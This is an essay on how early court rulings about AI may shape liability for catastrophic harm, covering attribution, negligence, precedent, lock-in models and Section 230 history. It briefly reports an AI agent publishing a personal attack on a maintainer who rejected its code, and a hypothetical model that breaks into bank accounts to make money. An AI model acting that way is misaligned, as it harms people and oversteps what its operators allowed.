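# How Early Court Rulings on AI May Shape Liability for Catastrophic Harm

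## What a court decides when it decides who acted

Attribution is the legal decision about which person or company did the act in question. In most lawsuits this is easy, because everyone agrees who drove the car or signed the letter. It is hard with AI models because several parties contribute to the output but none of them writes it. A developer trains the model, a deployer (often the same company) offers it in a service, and a user gives it instructions. When the output harms someone, each of them can blame the others.

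Courts in several countries are now hearing such disputes, most of which concern copied text, false statements, refunds or conversations with chatbots. AI models may one day cause far worse harm. Some of it may come from AI agents, which are models that take actions in software or the world over many steps instead of only answering questions. Whether today's rulings will govern those later cases depends first on what a court decides when it says who acted.

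### Four answers to one question

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) collects incidents in which it is hard to say who acted. In one, from February 2026, the maintainer of a software project rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. According to the maintainer, the agent then wrote a personal attack on the maintainer and published it online. The agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to other programmers and blog, and did not read the post before it went up.

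Suppose the post contained a damaging falsehood and the maintainer sues for defamation. Who published it?

On one view, the user acted, which here means the operator. The agent is an instrument, like a word processor with a timer, and the operator commits the wrong directly. The companies behind the model then face at most secondary liability, which is responsibility for helping, inducing or profiting from another person's wrong. That claim is harder to win because the maintainer must first prove the operator's wrong and then, usually, that the company knew about it or had the power to stop it.

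If a company was running the agent as a service, a court could instead say that the company, as deployer, published the post, much as a newspaper publishes what its staff write. The court could reason that the words came from the deployer's own system and so count as the deployer's words, which would make it directly liable. Or it could treat the software like a legal agent, meaning a person or firm that acts on behalf of another, the principal, who answers for the act. The company would be liable on either reasoning, but only the first avoids treating the software as an employee. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement on unintended AI harm, favours the first. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker, a member of the expert group behind the statement, summarises its position. An AI system is not a legal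 person, so nobody can answer for its wrongs as an employer answers for an employee's, but a business that uses AI to publish content will most likely be liable as a commercial publisher.

Blaming the developer turns the lawsuit into a claim about a defective product or carelessness. The maintainer no longer needs to show that the developer published anything, only that it built or released the model badly. Yao takes roughly this view of the February incident, arguing that a developer or deployer may bear the main responsibility if the system could publish attacks on people without review. Yao adds that the operator's share depends on how much freedom the operator knowingly gave the system and whether there were warning signs.

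The last answer is that no legal person acted, because the AI agent chose to write the post and nobody can sue an AI agent. Existing doctrine sometimes leaves no one liable even when nobody makes this argument. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. A human seller would be liable for fraud, but the developer committed no fraud, and US law imposes no general duty to avoid causing purely financial loss. In a New York case of 1931, *Ultramares v. Touche*, a lender who relied on a careless audit recovered nothing from the accountants for that reason. Ramakrishnan calls this gap a "remedial black hole". Yao notes that a defendant in California can no longer plead an AI system's autonomy as a defence on its own, which rules out one version of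 the argument that no legal person acted.

A court need not choose only one of these. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs outside contract, has long divided liability among several parties. Yao would also classify each harmful step separately, using the agent's logs. While an agent pursues the user's goal by means it chose itself, Yao compares it to an independent contractor, whose client is not usually liable for the contractor's methods. Once the agent has replaced the user's goal with another, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", a departure from the job so complete that the employer is no longer liable. The comparison is imperfect because the victim of a human employee's frolic can still sue the employee, whereas software has no money to pay damages. Yao therefore proposes strict product liability for the developer, which works only where a court accepts that software is a product.

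### Negligence, strict liability and proximate cause

Ramakrishnan writes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and thereby caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

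*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of researchers at an AI company who test a new model by asking it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. The AI company owes a duty to everyone its testing foreseeably puts at risk. If a careful company would have contained the test better, the AI company has breached that duty, and the breach led to the damage.

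Nobody in that case needs to decide whether the company or the model "wrote" the worm. Negligence claims are about the defendant's own conduct before the harm, so courts can often decide them without answering the attribution question that defamation and copyright claims raise. Ramakrishnan thinks courts should keep it that way, and gives the example of a user who asks a model whether a poisonous mushroom is edible, is told yes, and falls ill. One might call the model careless if it made the answer up, but not if it took the answer from a bad database that the developer had attached. The user is equally ill in both cases, and the developer may be equally at fault.

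The duty is broad for bodily injury and property damage but narrow for financial loss and emotional distress. A chatbot that upsets or defrauds someone can therefore raise a harder question of duty than an agent that wrecks a hospital's computers. If a company wins an early case because it owed no duty to prevent distress, that ruling would do very little to help it in a case over mass deaths.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the standard examples of a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off your hand and rubble that hits you when someone is blasting dynamite nearby. The owner and the blaster must pay even if they took every reasonable precaution, because the activity is uncommon and is dangerous even when done carefully. AI development might qualify, but van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts rarely add to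 the list of such activities and typically refuse to apply this rule to makers of dangerous objects once the objects have left the makers' control. Product liability is a separate body of law, part strict and part closer to negligence. Whether it covers AI models is unsettled. Ramakrishnan finds that no US state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service, and Whittaker reports that in England pure software probably falls outside the strict-liability statute.

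A careless defendant is not liable unless the harm is closely enough connected to their conduct. This requirement is called proximate cause, and courts often test it by asking whether the harm was foreseeable. In another example from van der Merwe and colleagues, a user tells a model to make money and it breaks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted. Whether that was foreseeable depends on how one describes it. Nobody foresaw this break-in at this bank, but plenty of people foresaw that a model with a goal might pursue it by illegal means. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that excusing a developer because the particular chain of events was novel misplaces responsibility. Yao accepts that the general description helps to establish a duty, but objects that it does not settle how a court should split the blame between developer and user.

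A third party's deliberate act can also break the chain of causation. US courts tend to excuse the defendant if the misuse was unforeseeable, and some have excused gun makers even when it was foreseeable. *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes the English taskforce as saying that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The taskforce considers the company unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses the system, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the company should have used its power to prevent the misuse. On that view, a company is more exposed to liability when no user directed the harm, so a ruling that attributes harm to a user would be a poor guide to those cases.

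### How one ruling binds the next

Suppose a US appeals court hears a claim that a chatbot reproduced a song's lyrics, and rules that the user who asked for them made the copy. That ruling is a precedent, a decision that later courts must follow or may draw on. Only its holding, the part necessary to the result, can bind them. Here the holding is that a person who asks a chatbot for particular lyrics makes the copy that comes back. If the judges add that the same would apply to an agent that copies lyrics with nobody asking, that is a passing remark, or dictum, which later courts may find persuasive or ignore.

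A ruling's influence also depends on which court issued it. A trial court hears the evidence and decides between the parties, but its view of the law binds no other court. An appellate court reviews trial courts' decisions, and its holdings bind the courts beneath it but are at most persuasive elsewhere. Copyright is federal law in the United States, so the US Supreme Court can settle a copyright question for the whole country. Tort law is mostly state law, and each state's highest court has the final word on its own. A federal judge who hears a state tort claim is partly predicting how that court would rule, and the state's courts are free to disagree.

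*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's death after conversations with a chatbot, shows how little a well-known ruling can decide. In 2025 a federal trial court in Florida refused to dismiss most of the suit. At that stage a judge takes the alleged facts as true and asks only whether the claim could succeed. Ramakrishnan records that the parties agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and four related ones, so there will be no verdict or appeal. A settlement compensates the victim but sets no precedent. The vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, and those that don't can take years or even decades.

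A later court that dislikes a binding precedent can distinguish it, which means declining to apply it because the new facts differ in a way that matters. In the lyrics example, an obvious difference would be that no one asked. Overruling, which rejects the earlier rule outright, is more drastic, and only a higher court or the court that made the rule can do it. Any judge with a plausible reason can distinguish a precedent, so it can lose most of its practical reach while officially remaining good law.

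Precedent has a weaker formal role in civil-law countries such as Germany, where private law is based on codes. A decision of the Federal Court of Justice, the highest civil court, does not generally bind lower courts in other cases. Rulings of the Federal Constitutional Court are the main exception. Lower courts usually follow the Federal Court of Justice anyway, since a judge who departs from its decisions can expect to be reversed on appeal. Courts could still come to treat an early German ruling on AI as settled, though more from habit and a wish for consistency than from obligation.

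### The lock-in hypothesis

Path dependence means that a later outcome depends on the order and content of earlier decisions. Lock-in is a strong form of path dependence, in which a rule persists despite a better alternative because it is hard to change. Applied to AI, the hypothesis is that courts decide small cases first, their answers to the attribution question spread across fields of law, and those answers persist when the stakes rise to catastrophic harm. Each part of this hypothesis could be true while the others are false. Catastrophic harm here means mass casualties or damage in the billions of dollars from one event or a linked series, though California's law on frontier models sets its own numerical threshold. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) name cyberattacks, the misuse of AI for bioweapons and loss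 of human control as the main concerns.

The claim about order looks mostly right so far, but "small" has to refer to the harm done by a single output, since copyright claims can add up to very large sums. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) counted 138 copyright suits against AI companies by 29 August 2026. The same site's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) found only 13 product liability suits and 6 defamation suits by 7 November 2025, and 7 of the 13 were filed the day before. The counts are nine months apart, so they are better evidence of which suits came first than of the current balance.

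More serious cases are now being filed, though. The Guardian (2026) reported 30 new suits against OpenAI over the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, which killed eight people and wounded dozens more. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT induced the shooter to attack. Lock-in depends on the order in which appellate courts rule, not the order in which people sue, so the lyrics cases will not have come first if they settle while the shooting cases go to judgment.

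There is more reason to doubt that rulings will spread from one field to another. The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project to set out principles for courts and legislatures, covers only bodily injury and property damage. The institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, leaves out copyright, defamation and privacy because each has "distinctive doctrinal questions". The English taskforce left out intellectual property too. Still, Ramakrishnan warns that a court's thinking about a product claim can distort its thinking about a negligence claim in the same suit, and says this has happened in gun cases. His own article also draws on another field, citing work on volition in copyright to support the point that an AI agent can have intentions in the sense tort law needs. But influence between two claims in one lawsuit does not show that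 a ruling on song lyrics would decide a wrongful-death case. Better evidence would be a later court relying on a ruling from another field on the specific point of who acted.

Persistence is the hardest part to test, because no court has yet ruled on an AI catastrophe. Such a case would depend heavily on foreseeability, which van der Merwe and colleagues call "a somewhat nebulous and pliable concept". Judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because making the defendant pay seems unfair. They have also limited liability for very large harms because it would be enormous or indeterminate. Courts may well rule differently when the stakes are higher, and not necessarily in the victims' favour. Even if an early rule survived, that alone would not prove lock-in, because a rule can last because it is a good one. Evidence for the hypothesis would be a case in which judges or legislators had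 a better rule available but kept the old one because it was too difficult to change.

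## How an early ruling can shape later ones

Courts often follow rulings that don't bind them. A judge who gets a state's first chatbot defamation case will read what judges elsewhere have written, partly because those judges have already analyzed the issues. The lock-in hypothesis relies heavily on this influence, since most rulings bind few other courts or none. Legal scholars and economists have several theories of how the influence works. They disagree about whether it eventually leads to good law, mostly because they assume different things about what later judges can learn and change.

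### Three kinds of path dependence

In *Path Dependence in the Law*, Hathaway borrows three theories from other disciplines and argues that the common law, which judges build case by case, fits all of them.

Economists use the term "increasing returns" when each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more attractive. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, gives the example of railway gauges. New lines have nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they connect to, even when engineers preferred another, because a shared gauge makes through traffic cheaper. In law, precedent saves judges effort. *The Virtue of Path Dependence in the Law* (Sourgens, 2016) summarises Hathaway's point that following precedent takes less work than solving the problem from scratch and gives a more precise answer. If three courts have held that the user makes the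 copy, a fourth can cite them in a paragraph, while a judge who blames the deployer has to explain why the other three were wrong. Each ruling therefore makes another like it more probable, as happened after *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a case on websites' liability for users' posts.

The evolutionary version comes from biology. Hathaway describes long periods in which the law barely changes, interrupted by short bursts of rapid change that biologists call punctuations. The law may permanently lag behind society, because society changes faster than courts adapt. A poor attribution rule could last for decades if no burst occurred. But an AI catastrophe might well cause one, so this version only partly supports the lock-in hypothesis. How much a burst can change a rule may depend on the rule's embeddedness, a term Bell (2013) uses in *Path Dependence and Legal Development* to mean roughly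 how many other parts of the law rely on it. A rule used only in copyright law is easier to drop than one that much of tort law depends on.

Sequencing comes from rational choice theory, where researchers study how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. If a court has several options but considers them two at a time, the order can determine the result. Suppose three appeal judges have to decide who answers for an AI agent's act, and rank the candidates like this:

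| Judge | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | User | Deployer | Developer |
| B | Deployer | Developer | User |
| C | Developer | User | Deployer |

If the first case is between the user and the deployer, judges A and C outvote B and hold the user liable. In a later case between the user and the developer, B and C choose the developer. If the first case had instead been between the deployer and the developer, A and B would have chosen the deployer, and A and C would then have chosen the user over the deployer in the next case. The same judges, with the same opinions, would have arrived at a different rule. The order has this effect only if precedent keeps courts from reconsidering the rejected option, and a real court could also divide liability. In both sequences the option considered last wins, so path dependence does not always favour the option that wins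 first.

Hathaway concludes that courts should consider following precedent less strictly where they expect path dependence to be especially harmful. Fast-changing technology seems to be one such area. Sourgens defends path dependence because slow, predictable change lets people plan and gives the law time to absorb new circumstances. That argument is stronger for a property owner who has planned around a rule than for a bystander in an AI catastrophe who has made no such plans.

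### One dispute taken as typical

Following a first ruling can do harm if the ruling is bad, and Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, doubts that first rulings are usually good. A judge who decides a case also makes a rule for many future cases that nobody has seen yet. Schauer argues that, on balance, the dispute before the judge misleads the judge in making that rule. Lawyers traditionally consider it a strength of the common law that judges make rules while deciding real disputes, because a real dispute shows how a rule works in practice.

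The argument draws on psychology. People overestimate how common something is when an example comes easily to mind, so someone who has just lived through a hurricane overestimates the chance of another. A judge may likewise treat the case at hand as typical of all the cases the rule will cover. First impressions also anchor later estimates, even when people know about the effect, and the striking features of one case influence what a judge looks for in others. Having to decide the case makes these distortions worse, because the judge wants the right result for the people in the courtroom and tends to announce whatever rule produces it most directly.

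Schauer's best-known example is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which an Alabama official used a libel suit to punish a newspaper during the civil rights struggle. The US Supreme Court, which had almost no experience of defamation law, adopted a rule so protective of the press that no other country had endorsed it forty years later. Schauer argues that the same judges would almost certainly have written a different rule on libelling public figures if asked for one without a particular case before them, though he does not say that the rule they chose was wrong. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the court set a general standard for expert witnesses while assessing the testimony of an expert who blamed the manufacturer for the failure of a bald, badly repaired tyre. Schauer offers these cases as proof that the distortion happens, but admits that they may not be typical.

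A judge in a lyrics case sees a person who typed a request and a machine that did what the person asked. If the judge thinks this is typical of AI, they may well write that whoever gives the instruction does the act. That rule is sensible enough for lyrics. But when an agent pursues a harmless instruction by harmful means, the rule oddly attributes the harmful act to the person who gave the instruction. It also doesn't identify who acted when nobody gave an instruction.

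Later courts could fix this, but Schauer thinks they will be slow. People tend to litigate when both sides believe they can win. Once a ruling makes the outcome of a type of case look clear, even if the ruling was wrong, the weaker side settles or never sues, and the appeals court loses its chance to reconsider. The case that does prompt a correction may be as unrepresentative as the first. But Schauer also thinks courts tinker too much with good rules, because they mostly see the few disputes that a rule handles badly. The bias in which cases reach court can therefore entrench a bad rule or destroy a good one, and only entrenchment supports the lock-in hypothesis.

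Schauer advises ruling narrowly and waiting until lower courts have seen a range of cases. Legislatures are not obviously better, since they also react to vivid events. Schauer later returned to this problem with Richard Zeckhauser.

Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers*, accepts most of this but thinks Schauer overlooks the benefits of ordinary legal research. Before ruling, a judge reads earlier decisions to see whether any applies. This usually turns up at least one other case where the existing rule worked well, which makes the judge less likely to change the rule because of one awkward case. If no earlier decision applies, the judge looks for analogies. Sherwin's example is a dispute over a cave between the owner of the land above and the owner of the entrance. Earlier courts had given minerals to the surface owner, so the court gives that owner the cave as well. Sherwin does not think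 the analogy proves anything, because caves and minerals are alike only if one already has a rule in mind. But searching for analogies makes the judge consider more situations. Analogies also tend to produce narrow rules, which do less damage when they are wrong.

Sherwin concedes that both habits carry old mistakes forward and, like Schauer, argues without data. For AI, a lot depends on which cases the judge reads. A judge who reads only other AI rulings will find more disputes over lyrics, refunds and chatbots, while reading cases about blasting and escaped animals as well will give a better idea of what an uncontrolled agent might do. Judges have little choice but to read cases from other areas while AI rulings are scarce, and they may stop once there are plenty.

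### Who chooses the cases

Judges can rule only on the disputes people bring, and some lawyers, known as "impact litigators", care more about the eventual rule than about the client. *Hard Cases Make Bad Law?* (Shahshahani, 2021) presents a mathematical model of these lawyers. The court in the model means well and knows the best general rule, but it also wants to spare the party in front of it from hardship and sometimes bends the rule to do so.

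Shahshahani gives a real example, *Garcia v. Google*, which is unrelated to the Character Technologies case. An actress with a small part in a film received death threats after the filmmakers dubbed over her lines to insult Muhammad. In 2014 a panel of federal appeals judges stretched copyright law to help her get the film's trailer taken down. A larger panel of the same court reversed the decision the next year.

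Shahshahani finds that impact litigators, lawyers who choose cases to advance an agenda, improve the law compared with a random selection of cases if they have only modest power to choose. This holds even when the rule they want is as far as possible from the best one. A lawyer who wants a clean rule avoids sympathetic clients with peculiar cases, because they would tempt the court to distort that rule, and most such cases would lead it to distort the best rule too. The advantage disappears when a lawyer with extreme aims has enough power to hold out for the ideal case, and society would then be better off without impact litigators.

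This result depends on Shahshahani's assumption that later judges cannot change a rule at will. If they could, choosing the first case would matter much less. The model is about lawyers, but an AI company that faces dozens of similar suits has some of the same power. It can offer to settle the suits with facts that hurt its case and fight the ones with facts that help it through appeal. Plaintiffs' lawyers can choose their clients and where to sue, but an individual client who needs money has a reason to accept a good offer, regardless of how settling affects the law.

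Another of Shahshahani's results gives a reason to doubt lock-in. When a case involves special hardship, the court is more likely to bend the law if the case is also important. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes complained of a similar effect in a 1904 dissent, describing a pressure before which "even well settled principles of law will bend". A lawsuit over mass deaths would put far more of that pressure on judges than a lawsuit over lyrics. Such bending would be an improvement, however, if the settled rule had been designed for trivial harms.

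### Whether judge-made law improves

Suppose the first rule is poor. Economists and political scientists have built several models of what happens next, and they get quite different results.

*The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2006) starts with the example of a dog bite. Let *a* be the dog's aggressiveness and *d* the crowdedness of the place, each between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely. The best rule makes the owner of an unleashed dog liable whenever *a* + *d* is at least 1. Even a gentle dog should be on a leash in a playground, and even a fierce one can run free in an empty forest. The first judge hears only about the dog's aggressiveness, and so sets a threshold for *a* alone. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best threshold is 0.5, which still gives the wrong answer in a quarter of all cases.

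A later judge has to accept that threshold but can distinguish the precedent by also considering crowdedness (*d*). The best refinement makes owners of gentle dogs liable when *d* is at least 0.75 and owners of fierce dogs liable when it is at least 0.25. This halves the error rate, from one case in four to one in eight. In AI cases, the first judge might consider only whether a user asked for the output, and a later judge might also consider how much freedom the agent had.

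The judges in this model are biased, some towards owners and others towards victims. Changing the law takes effort, so only judges who strongly dislike the current rule try to change it, and they can abuse their power to distinguish cases. If the first judge made every owner liable, a later one could limit liability to the most crowded places imaginable, which would abolish liability in practice without overruling the first decision. Gennaioli and Shleifer therefore find that the law becomes fully efficient, meaning that it minimises the combined cost of bites and precautions, only under "implausibly strict" conditions. Change is still beneficial on average because the biases of different judges cancel out and every distinction adds a relevant fact. The result relies on both assumptions, and it would be less reassuring if most judges leaned the same way.

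*Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World* (Callander and Clark 2017) leaves bias aside and assumes that judges know much less. A higher court learns the right answer to a case only by hearing it, and it can hear very few, so lower courts have to extrapolate from those. The paper assumes that the right answer changes with the facts along a jagged line, modeled as Brownian motion with a steady trend plus random ups and downs. If the line were straight and its slope known, one precedent would settle every case. On the jagged line, with only one precedent, the variance of a lower court's guess grows in proportion to the distance between the new case and the old one, so the standard deviation doubles when the new case is four times as far away.

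Under these conditions, lower courts do best by reasoning from analogy. The resulting law depends on which cases the higher court happened to hear, and it gathers exceptions over time without ever getting simpler. All of this follows from the assumption of jaggedness. If that assumption is right, a ruling on song lyrics is a good guide to other cases about song lyrics but a very poor guide to a case about an attack on a power grid. Lower courts might use it anyway because they have no closer precedent.

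Cameron and Kornhauser (2023), in *Learning the Law Together*, are more optimistic. Their judge learns a little about the best rule from each case and gradually sorts the possible disputes into the right categories. Which cases come up affects how the law develops, but it eventually converges on the best rule, so the law can be path dependent without lock-in. This requires a steady supply of informative cases and a judge who keeps learning from them. Convergence is faster when people adapt their behaviour to existing rulings, because more of the disputes that reach court are then new. If studying cases takes significant effort, however, the judge rationally stops early and continues to get some of them wrong.

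Relying on a large number of cases to improve the law is a poor fit for catastrophic harm. Courts may get hundreds of copyright disputes to learn from, but nobody should want them to learn about AI catastrophes through repeated disasters. A sound rule reached after the tenth disaster would come too late for the victims of the first. A judge can help those victims by noticing a relevant fact that was absent from earlier cases, which is also how the law improves in Gennaioli and Shleifer's model.

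### A test on 461 decisions

Researchers have modeled how legal rules develop more often than they have collected data on it. Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010), in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, collected every US state appellate decision they could find from 1970 to 2005 that applied the economic loss rule to a construction dispute, 461 in all. The rule, which is related to the one in *Ultramares*, bars tort claims for purely financial loss. For example, if a builder fits windows carelessly and they let in rain, the owner cannot sue in tort for the cost of refitting them but can sue for furniture the rain ruins.

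Niblett and colleagues chose construction because the disputes are similar and because there is a decent argument for one best rule. In all but 11 cases, the parties had a contract or could have had one, so they could have settled in advance who would pay. The researchers read each decision and recorded the main exception, if any, that the court used to allow a tort claim. They looked at the rule each court applied, not at who won, so that a skewed mix of appeals would be less likely to distort the results.

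They then compared the decisions with two versions of the efficient rule. The strict version allows no exceptions, and the moderate version allows only those that nearly all states recognise, such as fraud. If the law were converging on either version, the exceptions outside it should have become rarer. This happened to some extent for the first 25 years, but in the last decade courts increasingly created exceptions that only a few states accepted. Some states moved closer to the rule while others moved away. The law did not converge on either version or settle into any other stable position.

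Niblett and colleagues found contradictory rulings in cases that looked nearly identical. This suggests that the courts were not just responding to details missing from the dataset, although the researchers could not test this directly.

This is evidence against both strong lock-in and steady improvement. Economists who write about path dependence usually imagine a system that settles into one of several stable outcomes, with early events deciding which one, according to a reference article on FindLaw. Construction law didn't settle, at least not within 35 years. Early rulings may still have mattered within each state. Different starting points could explain why the states diverged, but so could differences in local politics or in the claims plaintiffs brought. Niblett and colleagues also found that federal precedents influenced state courts without binding them, which supports the idea that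 rulings spread by persuasion.

It is only one rule, and it is contested. Niblett and colleagues expect the law to converge faster where judges agree on what it should achieve. But judges have no such agreement about AI attribution, and most tort law belongs to the states. Outside federal fields such as copyright, differing state rules therefore seem more likely than a single early answer that every state adopts.

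### A worked example

Competent courts can settle on the wrong rule by following earlier rulings. Suppose there are two possible attribution rules, one of them better for small disputes, and each court, judging alone, would pick the better one with probability 0.7. Courts rule one after another and can see all the earlier rulings. Once one rule leads by two rulings, every later court follows it. This is reasonable for a court that trusts its own judgement no more than any other court's, because even if it disagreed, its own view would only cut the lead to one.

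There are three ways the first two rulings can go:

- Both courts pick the better rule, with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.
- Both pick the worse rule, with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.
- They disagree, with probability 0.42, and the contest starts again from zero.

Disagreement only delays the result, so the probability that the worse rule wins is 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 15.5%. Courts settle the matter after fewer than four rulings on average. If 25 courts decided independently and the majority prevailed, the worse rule would win less than 2% of the time, so most of the errors come from courts following each other too soon.

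The first ruling has a large effect on which rule eventually wins. The worse rule wins about 5% of the time when the first court chooses the better rule, and 41% of the time when it doesn't.

Now suppose the better rule for small disputes has a 60% chance of also being the better one for catastrophes. The settled rule can suit catastrophes in two ways. Either courts settled on the better rule and it carries over, or they settled on the worse rule and it happens to be the right one for catastrophes:

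(0.845 × 0.6) + (0.155 × 0.4) = 0.507 + 0.062 = 0.569

So the settled rule suits catastrophes about 57% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. Even if courts judged every small dispute correctly, the figure would rise only to 60%. A court that ignored the earlier rulings and judged a catastrophe afresh, with the same 70% chance of being right, would do better.

All these probabilities are invented, and the 60% matters most. If it were below 50%, deciding small disputes correctly would make the settled rule a worse fit for catastrophes. The model also treats every court as equal and assumes courts count earlier rulings without considering their reasoning. In reality, one decision by a state's highest court outweighs any number of trial court rulings, and many disputes settle before a court rules.

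The largest omission is that courts can distinguish and overrule earlier cases. If the court in a catastrophe case distinguished the old rule half the time and then decided afresh, the chance of a suitable rule would rise to (0.5 × 0.569) + (0.5 × 0.7), or about 63%. It would rise further if judges distinguished mainly when the old rule fitted badly, when they have the most reason to do so. Overruling would break the sequence, but a court can also change course by reinterpreting the earlier cases, as New York's highest court did when it let a car buyer sue the manufacturer in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916).

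## Two earlier precedents, one that lasted and one that fell

Long before anyone sued over a chatbot, courts had to decide who is liable when several parties play a part in causing harm. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a US federal appeals court ruled that an online service is not liable for what its users post. That rule still stands after 29 years, though courts have recently narrowed it. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), an English court ruled that a driver hurt by a badly maintained mail coach could not sue the man who maintained it, because the two had no contract. American courts adopted this rule, but New York's highest court abandoned it for negligence claims in 1916.

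### The posts about Ken Zeran

In April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone used an America Online (AOL) bulletin board to advertise T-shirts with offensive slogans about the attack. The post told buyers to call "Ken" at the Seattle home number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts. Zeran soon began to receive death threats, but he couldn't change the number because he ran a business from it. An AOL employee promised to remove the post but refused to publish a retraction, and more posts appeared over the next few days. By the end of the month, Zeran was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. Then a radio announcer in Oklahoma City read the advertisement on air.

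Zeran never sued the author of the posts, whom he said he could not identify because AOL kept poor records. He sued AOL for removing the posts too slowly, refusing to retract them and failing to screen for new ones. AOL relied on Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act, which forbids courts to treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Chief Judge Wilkinson (1997), in *Zeran v. America Online*, took this to bar any lawsuit over "a publisher's traditional editorial functions", such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter a post.

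Zeran had argued for a narrower reading of Section 230. In defamation law, a publisher can be liable for a false statement without knowing that it was in the publication, while a distributor, such as a bookshop, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know. Section 230 doesn't mention distributors, so Zeran argued that a service remained liable as a distributor once somebody had told it about a defamatory post. Wilkinson replied that distributors are one kind of publisher, and that a service that receives a complaint has to decide whether to keep the post, which is a publisher's decision.

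Wilkinson also thought that liability after notice would work badly. A service with millions of posts could not investigate every complaint, so it would delete whatever people complained about, and anyone could silence a critic by complaining. Services would also stop looking for offensive material, since finding it would count as notice. Congress had passed Section 230 partly to avoid that result. In 1995 a New York court had held the online service Prodigy to a publisher's strict standard, partly because Prodigy screened its message boards, which gave other services a reason not to screen theirs.

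FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL*, a critique of the ruling, argues that Congress was worried about the kind of publisher liability seen in the Prodigy case and that Wilkinson went well beyond the statute. The statute's wording allows either reading. Wilkinson based his argument for the broader one on predictions about how companies would behave. The court made those predictions without hearing evidence, when about 40 million people used the internet.

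### From defamation to assault and terrorism

*Zeran* was the first federal appeals ruling on Section 230, according to RCFP's *Court finds America Online protected from suit over content* (1997). The ruling bound only the federal courts in five states, but other courts followed it. The legal database vLex lists 346 later cases that cite Wilkinson's opinion, though a court can cite a decision without agreeing with it.

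A California appeals court accepted the argument about distributors, but the state's supreme court reversed it in 2006. Justice Corrigan's opinion in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* stressed how many courts had interpreted the section the same way. The court admitted that such broad immunity had troubling consequences but left it to Congress to change the law. The lock-in hypothesis predicts that judges will keep a rule even when they dislike its results. However, the California judges also thought Wilkinson had read the statute correctly, so they may have followed the rule for that reason.

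Courts needed only a small step to extend this protection to physical harm. Zeran had described AOL's conduct as negligence, and Wilkinson had treated the claim as defamation under another name. Later courts treated other claims the same way, applying Section 230 if the company could have avoided liability only by monitoring or removing what users posted. In *Doe v. MySpace* (2008), a man had sexually assaulted a 14-year-old girl he met through the site, and her mother argued that MySpace should have checked ages. In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), a man's former partner used fake profiles on a dating app to send hundreds of strangers to his home and workplace, and he argued that the app was a defective product. Both plaintiffs lost, as did the families of terrorism victims in *Force v. Facebook* (2019), who blamed Facebook's algorithm for recommending Hamas's posts. Midpage's *Patterson v. Meta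 Platforms, Inc*, a summary of a later case, gives the holding as that platforms don't lose their protection by making such recommendations.

Within about twenty years, courts were therefore using a rule from a dispute over prank phone calls to decide cases about rape and terrorism. The early answer lasted as the stakes rose, but courts were applying the same statute each time, and its wording is not limited to defamation.

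### How courts narrowed the rule

The first big exception was *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed, and the parents of two boys who died in a car crash at over 100 miles an hour said it encouraged reckless driving. A federal appeals court let the claim go ahead because it concerned the filter's design and did not depend on anything a user had posted.

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another federal appeals court went further. A ten-year-old girl had died attempting a choking "challenge" after TikTok's algorithm recommended a video of it. The court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so TikTok could not claim that somebody else had provided them. That ruling is hard to reconcile with *Force*. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes a three-way split among the federal appeals courts that the Supreme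 Court has not yet resolved.

In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a young woman said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this worsened her mental health. Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles trial court ruled that Section 230 protects publishing decisions but not design decisions. That ruling let the plaintiff's lawyers build their case on features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and beauty filters (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). Unlike the approach in *Anderson*, this one doesn't require a court to decide whose speech the posts were.

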